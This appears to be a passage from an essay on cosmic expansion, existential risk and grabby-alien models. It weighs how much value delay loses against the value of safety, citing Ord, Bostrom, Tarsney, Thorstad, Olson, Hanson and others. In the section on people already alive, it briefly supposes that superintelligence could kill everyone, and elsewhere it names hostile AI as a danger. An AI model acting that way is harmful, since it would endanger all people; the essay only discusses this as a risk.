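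But a risk of one in 10,000 per century is still one in a million per year, about 5,500 times the fraction of reachable galaxies lost to expansion each year. According to Ord's table, waiting a million years would put 0.02 percent of the galaxies out of reach. If humanity stayed on Earth for that time with no new protection against natural disasters, it would also have a 63 percent chance of an existential catastrophe.

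This is a reason to spread out, or to get better at deflecting asteroids, but not to hurry to other galaxies. Settlements around a few nearby stars would remove most of the natural risk, and the loss from waiting would then be much smaller.

Ord thinks human-made risks are far larger, and puts the total risk at about one in six this century. Spread evenly, that is about 0.18 percent a year, or about 10 million times the yearly loss from expansion. If this risk continued until humanity settled space, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile only if it reduced later risk by nearly two percentage points. The galaxies lost in those ten years would hardly affect the decision.

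Speeding up has a similar problem. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord imagines that all progress moves forward by a year. If humanity's end has a fixed date, such as when the Sun burns out, people skip a year at today's quality of life and gain one at the final, presumably much higher, quality. If progress itself causes the end, for example through a weapon that someone eventually invents, the end also comes a year earlier, so people skip a year and get nothing in return.

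Bostrom's argument for speed assumes that the end comes at a fixed date, however fast we progress. Ord does not say whether a fixed date is more likely than one that progress brings forward, and he does not claim that progress is bad. He points out that if the final years are ten times as good as the present ones, advancing progress is worthwhile in expectation as long as the chance of a fixed date is above 10 percent.

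On Bostrom's numbers, a final year with 10³⁸ people would have about 10²⁸ times today's population. Speeding up would therefore be better than doing nothing if the chance of a fixed end date were more than about one in 10²⁸, though preventing a catastrophe would still be worth far more. This result depends on a willingness to act on almost any probability if the possible gain is large enough.

### People who are already alive

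The argument so far counts people who will exist only if things go well. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom also considers a "person-affecting" view, on which our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway. On this view, extinction is bad because it would shorten about six billion lives by an average of 40 years. That would be a terrible disaster, but Bostrom puts it on roughly the same scale as poverty or disease.

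The exception is if some people alive today could live long enough to benefit from settling space, perhaps because researchers find a way to stop ageing. Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below about 1 percent. The possible benefit to these people is so large that speed matters, since they have to survive until the technology arrives. Someone with this view has to weigh speed against safety, while a utilitarian who counts everyone equally should always choose safety.

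Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies the person-affecting view to AI that far exceeds human abilities. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence could raise this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If launching it now has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises average life expectancy when

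(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means any x below about 97 percent. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the threshold would be 33 percent.

When Bostrom lets safety research reduce the risk over time, waiting often becomes the best choice in his model, though usually for less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

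In the paper, Bostrom cites the 2003 argument, without retracting it, for the point that very long delays can be best if future generations count. He leaves that side of the question for later work. In a preface to the version he posted online, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says this work "might never get done" and that finding the best timeline overall would require considering other factors.

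The 2026 calculation does not use the number of reachable galaxies. Bostrom puts current deaths at 170,000 a day. At that rate, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year delay. Over the same period, expansion would put about two billionths of the reachable galaxies out of reach.

### How much depends on the distant galaxies

The total number of galaxies does not matter for weighing delay against risk, because both losses are fractions of the same total. It matters for comparing protection of the distant future with help for people now. Longtermists, who judge our most important choices mainly by their effects on the far future, often make that comparison, and the size of the reachable universe makes their case look much stronger.

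In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney tests how well this argument holds up when the effects of our actions fade over time. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on preventing existential catastrophe would, on a deliberately pessimistic guess, raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

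In Tarsney's main model, survivors spread out from Earth at a tenth of light speed, with 300 million people around each star they settle. The value of the second grant is

p × ∫ V(t) e^(−rt) dt.

Here p is the increase in the chance of survival, and V(t) is the value the civilization produces each year, which grows roughly as the cube of time. The rate r is the yearly chance of an event that cancels the grant's effect. This could be a later catastrophe, or the rise of another civilization that would have replaced humanity if humanity had died out.

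The exponential term eventually outweighs the cubic term, so even a small r limits how much of the future counts. The table gives Tarsney's results, and its last column shows how far settlers would have travelled by then.

| r (per year) | Value compared with the health grant | 99% of the value arrives within | Distance settled (light years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.0003 times | 10,000 years | 1,000 |
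| 1.35 × 10⁻⁴ | equal | 74,000 years | 7,400 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 33,000 times | 1 million years | 100,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 billion times | 83 million years | 8.3 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 4 × 10¹⁵ times | 10 billion years | 1 billion |

Preventing catastrophe wins if r is below about one in 7,400 per year. At r = 10⁻⁵ it wins easily, but nearly all the value still comes from the Milky Way. Other galaxies contribute most of the value only when r is below about one in ten million. Tarsney leaves cosmic expansion out of the model because it matters only at values of r where the longtermist grant already wins by a huge margin. Expansion removes about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the reachable volume per year, so it has little effect on the total unless r is similarly small.

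If people never leave the Solar System, r has to be below about one in 80 million for the longtermist grant to be the better choice. Tarsney thinks this requirement is very demanding, although less pessimistic assumptions about the grant would relax it a great deal.

He also points out that nobody knows r, and that even a small chance of a very good future can dominate the expected value. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that humanity settles space, a one in 1,000 chance that r is then at most 10⁻⁶, and a one in a million chance that each star supports vast numbers of simulated people, the combined probability is one in a trillion. That is still enough to make the longtermist grant's expected value at least 10¹¹ times the health grant's. One reviewer suggested that the probability of the simulated people might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which Tarsney considers overconfident.

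Tarsney concludes that longtermism holds if we simply maximize expected value, but that it may rely on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, which many people doubt should guide our decisions. He suggests that longtermists may need to think in thousands or millions of years rather than billions. He does not test strategies for speeding up progress, so his results bear on Bostrom's case for safety but not directly on how much value delay loses.

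In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that longtermists overlook how many later dangers humanity would also have to survive. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need to keep existential risk below about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put the current risk at 15 to 20 percent.

If later centuries carry a constant risk, reducing risk by one percentage point is worth far less than Bostrom's 10 million years. With a risk of 20 percent in every century and a constant population, reducing this century's risk by one point adds only about five years to humanity's expected future. If the risk is 1 percent in later centuries, it adds 100 years.

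Thorstad applies this to an earlier estimate that a $250 billion programme against biological threats could save a year of life for between 13 cents and $5. If the total risk is 20 percent per century, and only the reduction in this century's risk is counted, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000. He estimates that the best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100.

Constant risk is a strong assumption. Many longtermists think that risk is unusually high now and will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Thorstad mostly sets this possibility aside, but even a small chance of it matters a great deal. If there is a 1 percent chance that surviving this century leads to a billion safe years, Bostrom's one-percentage-point reduction in risk is worth 100,000 years of delay. Bentham's Bulldog (2025) rejects Thorstad's conclusion in *Contra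 Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, and a comment on *Extinction risk and longtermism* criticizes Thorstad for neglecting model uncertainty and prefers Tarsney's approach. Counting a small chance of lasting safety makes the value of safety large again, but it relies on the kind of reasoning about small probabilities that Tarsney worries about.

Spreading through space would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Tarsney notes that it may offer little protection against engineered diseases, war or hostile AI, which he considers the greater dangers. Thorstad objects that longtermists often assume people will fill whatever room they have. Standard population models give a significant chance that the number of people on Earth will fall well below one billion, even though the planet could support many more.

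## How much other civilizations would leave to humanity

All the counts so far assume that humanity is the only civilization spreading between galaxies. If others are spreading too, they may settle many of the galaxies within our reach before we get there. Nobody has detected another civilization, so estimates of how many galaxies they would leave us come from models of how often expanding civilizations appear and how fast they spread.

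### Spheres that grow until they meet

Olson (2015), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, took his mathematics from the physics of phase transitions, in which bubbles of a new phase appear at random and grow until they fill all of space. In his model, civilizations appear at random places and spread in every direction at a constant speed v until they run into each other. The fraction of space that nobody has reached by time t is

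g(t) = exp[−∫ f(t′) V(t′,t) dt′], from the Big Bang to t.

Here f(t′) is the number of expanding civilizations that appear at time t′, per unit of comoving volume and per unit of time. It leaves out civilizations that stay at home. V(t′,t) is the comoving volume that a civilization born at t′ has filled by time t:

V(t′,t) = (4π/3) × [∫ v dt″ / a(t″)]³, from t′ to t.

A civilization born at t′ can have reached a given galaxy by time t only if it started within a sphere of volume V(t′,t) around that galaxy. The integral in the first formula is the expected number of such civilizations. If they appear independently, the chance that there are none is e to the power of minus that number, which is where the exponential comes from.

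Olson (2018), in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, reduced this to something anyone can work out by hand. He writes f(t) as αF(t), where F(t) describes how the rate changes over cosmic history and α is its peak value. If intelligent life appears mainly on Earth-like planets around Sun-like stars, after several billion years of evolution, the fraction still untouched today is

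g = exp(−1,268 α v³),

with distances in billions of light years, time in billions of years and v as a fraction of light speed.

The value of α is almost completely unknown, but it has a plausible upper limit. If expanding civilizations were very common, they would have filled space long ago, and humanity would be an implausibly late arrival. Olson sets the limit at α = 1/(1,268 v³), which would put us among the last 7 to 10 percent of civilizations at our stage to appear in untouched space. For civilizations expanding at half the speed of light, and with Ord's galaxy density, this is one new expanding civilization per billion years for about every 140 million galaxies. At the limit, the exponent is −1, so 37 percent of space is still untouched.

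The expected number of these civilizations that we could see is 1,268 α(1 − v³), where the v³ term subtracts those that would already have arrived here. At the upper limit on α, this number is v⁻³ − 1, which is seven if they travel at half the speed of light and less than one if they travel faster than 80 percent of it.

*On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (Olson, 2020) extended the calculation to infinite time, which raises the number from 1,268 to about 208,000. The table uses both numbers for civilizations that expand at half the speed of light.

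| Rate of appearance | Space others hold now | Expected number visible | Space others eventually fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olson's upper limit | 63% | 7 | nearly all |
| 1/10 of the limit | 10% | 0.7 | nearly all |
| 1/100 of the limit | 1% | 0.07 | 81% |
| 1/1,000 of the limit | 0.1% | 0.007 | 15% |

In the third row, we would probably see no other civilizations, and 99 percent of space would be free today, but others would eventually take most of it if humanity stayed at home. The last column is the least reliable because it depends on how often life appears many billions of years from now.

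### The grabby aliens model

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) use a similar model to explain why humanity appeared so early. About 95 percent of stars will outlive the Sun, and some will last two thousand times as long. If their planets can support life, most civilizations should appear long after today. They propose that "grabby" civilizations, which expand quickly and visibly change the space they control, will soon fill the universe, so any civilization that appears in empty space has to appear early.

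If no other grabby civilization has arrived first, the chance that one has started in a given small region by time t is (t/k)ⁿ. The model's three parameters are the power n, the timescale k and the speed of expansion.

The power comes from the "hard steps" theory, which the physicist Brandon Carter introduced in 1983. In this theory, evolution had to get through several steps so unlikely that each would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n steps in time T is proportional to Tⁿ, so with six steps, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely. On the rare planets where every step happens, the steps tend to be evenly spaced, with a similar gap between the last one and the end of habitability. Earth has about 1.1 billion of its 5.4 billion habitable years left, which suggests about four steps. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth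 became habitable, which suggests 12 or 13. Hanson and colleagues use six as a middle value and consider anything from 3 to 12 plausible.

"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" fits the timescale by treating today's date as a random draw from the dates when grabby civilizations begin. This assumes only that humanity has some chance of becoming grabby.

The speed estimate is based on our not seeing any other civilizations. In the model, others control a third to a half of space at a typical starting date. If they were expanding slowly, we should see regions they had altered, which would look much larger in the sky than the full Moon. We see none, which is strong evidence against speeds below about a third of light speed. Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light.

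With these values, grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe. Our descendants could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years, and each civilization ends up with between 10⁵ and 3 × 10⁷ galaxies. For humanity, that would be between 0.0005 and 0.15 percent of Ord's 20 billion affectable galaxies.

The share by volume is about half as large, because Hanson and colleagues count more small galaxies, which makes their galaxy density a little over twice Ord's. Their range corresponds to spheres with radii of about 230 million to 1.5 billion light years, or 0.0003 to 0.08 percent of the affectable volume.

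These shares assume that civilizations stop when they meet and keep what they have. Hanson and colleagues also approximate cosmic expansion with a power law that has no event horizon. The approximation probably has little effect on humanity's share, since neighbours would meet long before the horizon limited their expansion.

The hard steps are more controversial. Mills and colleagues challenge them in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024). They object to assuming that life on Earth evolved independently of changes in the Sun, and to dismissing environmental conditions that could have delayed our appearance. If such conditions held evolution back, humans could have appeared late in Earth's habitable period without any very improbable steps. They think human-like life was more likely than the model implies, though they do not claim that *Homo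 sapiens* was inevitable.

The grabby model can accommodate part of this criticism. Hanson and colleagues allow for fixed delays, which shorten the time available for the hard steps and lower the estimate of n. If there were no hard steps at all, they would lose their basis for estimating n, and our early arrival would be much less puzzling. Humanity's share would not necessarily be larger, though, because if intelligent life arose more easily, there would be more potential rivals. It would also be harder to explain why we see none.

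### How few launches it takes

*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping 2026) extends an older argument to the whole universe, without using the hard steps. Michael Hart and Frank Tipler argued in 1975 and 1980 that self-copying probes could have crossed the Milky Way many times over by now, so nobody in it can ever have launched any. Kipping's version has three parameters: how often a galaxy launches an expansion, how fast the expansion travels and when the first launches become possible. He assumes that overrun galaxies no longer produce observers like us.

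The fraction of galaxies taken by now is 1 − exp(−X), where X is Olson's integral plus a small term for launches from within the galaxy itself. If launches could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, half of all galaxies would be taken by now if:

- about one galaxy in a million had launched an expansion at a tenth of light speed, or
- about one in a billion had launched one at close to light speed.

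The requirements differ by a factor of a thousand because volume grows with the cube of speed. At the galaxy density Kipping uses, one in a billion amounts to only about five launches in a region the size of the affectable universe.

The results are also sensitive to the starting date. If launches could begin only after 7.3 billion years, the slower expansion would require launches from one galaxy in 240,000. Only ten times as many launches would take the universe from half full to 99.9 percent full, and the true rate is uncertain by many orders of magnitude. A nearly empty universe and a nearly full one therefore both initially seem more likely than one in between.

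### Why we might see nobody

The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens when they could have arisen in so many places. It is usually about the Milky Way, but Armstrong and Sandberg extended it by calculating how many other galaxies could have sent probes here by now. The number is 2.57 million if the probes left two billion years ago at half the speed of light, and 388 million if they left five billion years ago at 99 percent of light speed.

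The simplest explanation for why we see no other civilizations is that there are none. In support of this view, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the paradox comes from overconfidence about the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilizations by multiplying several factors, such as the chance that life begins on a suitable planet. When they use realistic uncertainty for each factor instead of a single best guess, they find a large probability of little or no alien life.

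The other explanation is that expanding civilizations are common, but we could only have appeared where they have not yet arrived. If they travel at nearly the speed of light, they arrive soon after the first light from their expansion, so hardly anyone sees them before they arrive. In Olson's model, if others already held half the universe and expanded at half the speed of light, we would have a 99 percent chance of seeing at least one of them. At 90 percent of light speed, the chance would be only 23 percent.

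Which explanation looks better depends on how we should reason from our own existence. The self-sampling assumption treats us as a random draw from the observers like us who actually exist. Kipping points out that this alone does little to distinguish an empty universe from a nearly full one, since observers like us find themselves in untouched space in either case. The self-indication assumption gives more weight to universes that contain more observers in our position, which favours a universe where civilizations are common but have not yet taken every galaxy. In Kipping's model, the weight is greatest when 63 percent of galaxies are taken.

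Using the self-indication assumption, Olson finds that the chance of at least one expanding civilization being visible is 1 − v³, where v is the expansion speed as a fraction of the speed of light. That gives 88 percent at half the speed of light and 3 percent at 99 percent. At the slower speed, he would expect life to fill about 95 percent of space eventually, even if a perfect search found nobody. He considers the assumption the weakest part of the argument because it favours plentiful life so strongly that it can outweigh direct evidence.

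In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, Tristan Cook compares the two assumptions. With self-indication, he is almost certain that humanity will have many rivals. With self-sampling, and contrary to Hanson and colleagues, he is about 85 percent confident that it will have none, unless planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life. In one world he simulates, about 7,000 grabby civilizations appear in each volume the size of the observable universe, and humanity gets about 0.1 percent of the region it could affect. In another, about 150 appear, and humanity gets 31 percent.

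Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, work out what self-indication implies for our prospects. Let q be the chance that a civilization at our stage will expand, and v the speed at which it would do so. Self-indication divides the prior probability of each value of q by q, and that of each value of v by v³, because low values leave more room for civilizations like ours to appear. For example, someone who starts out thinking that q is equally likely to be 50 percent or 1 percent should become 98 percent confident that it is 1 percent. Some civilizations may fail to expand because they choose to stay at home, but Olson and Ord show that the same adjustment raises the estimate of every independent extinction risk that all civilizations face.

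The effect on speed is even stronger. Someone undecided between top speeds of 10 and 90 percent of light speed should become about 99.9 percent confident in the lower one. At that speed, even craft that keep re-accelerating could reach only a thousandth of Ord's galaxies.

Finding no other civilizations counters this shift toward the lower speed, because if many civilizations were expanding slowly, we should see many of them. If a search certain to detect any that exist found none, confidence in the lower speed would return to 50 percent, compared with about 63 percent for a search that would detect half of them. Olson and Ord leave open what fraction existing surveys would have detected. No search changes the estimate of q, which recovers only if humanity begins to expand.

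Expansion may also be hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread without the large energy use that astronomers look for, which would make an empty sky weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. Hanson and colleagues accept that their lower limit on expansion speed would not hold if expanding civilizations made only subtle changes. But quiet civilizations would still take up space, so our appearance in a seemingly untouched galaxy would limit how common they can be.

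### Delay with rivals

Rivals increase the share of our potential territory that we lose by waiting. Suppose humanity and its nearest rival expand at the same speed and would meet after a time T if humanity started now. Each year of delay moves the meeting point half a year's travel closer to us, because the rival covers half of the gap. As in Ord's calculation, the share of the volume lost is three times the share of the radius, or roughly

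3 / (2T).

The speed cancels out, so the fraction lost each year depends only on the meeting time. With Hanson and colleagues' meeting times of 200 million to 2 billion years, the loss is between one part in 130 million and one part in 1.3 billion a year. That is about 4 to 40 times the loss from cosmic expansion alone, which is one part in 5 billion. The estimate is probably too high, because the calculation places every frontier at the distance of the nearest one. The number of galaxies lost is still much smaller than Ord's three a year, because the territory is so much smaller. A civilization with 30 million galaxies and a meeting time of 2 billion years would lose about one galaxy every 44 years.

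On these figures, safety still matters more than speed. If humanity is otherwise almost certain to survive, reducing existential risk by one percentage point makes up for a delay of roughly 1.3 to 13 million years, compared with about 50 million without rivals. Rivals make very long delays much worse, because they could take even the Local Group, which cosmic expansion would leave within reach. The nearest rival would reach the Milky Way after 2T, or 400 million to 4 billion years, and a civilization that had not started by then might have nothing left to settle.

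In *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, Finnveden estimates how many reachable galaxies other civilizations would settle if humanity never expanded. Under the self-indication assumption, and with probes that keep returning to 80 percent of light speed, he expects others to hold 95 percent of the reachable universe before we arrive. Without us, they would eventually reach about 70 percent of the remaining 5 percent, and the other 30 percent would stay empty. Humanity's expansion would therefore increase the share of reachable galaxies in use by only about 1.5 percentage points.

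Whether the rest count as lost depends on what others would do with them. If a galaxy in their hands is worth x times what it would be worth in ours, then not settling our 5 percent loses, as a fraction of its full value,

0.3 + 0.7(1 − x).

If others would use their galaxies as well as we would, x is 1 and the loss is 30 percent. If their use is worthless, x is 0 and the loss is 100 percent. If they would fill the galaxies with suffering, x is negative and the loss is more than 100 percent. Finnveden concludes that people who expect other civilizations to do good have some reason to work on improving humanity's future rather than on preventing extinction from causes other than AI. People who expect them to do harm have some reason to work on preventing such extinction instead.

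How much humanity would lose to other civilizations also depends on why it wants the galaxies. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculates that if humanity expanded at 80 percent of light speed without meeting anyone, about five-sixths of the volume it settled could never send a signal back to the Milky Way. Settlements there could be valuable for the sake of their inhabitants, but a civilization that wanted resources only to help its home galaxy would lose nothing if others took that volume.
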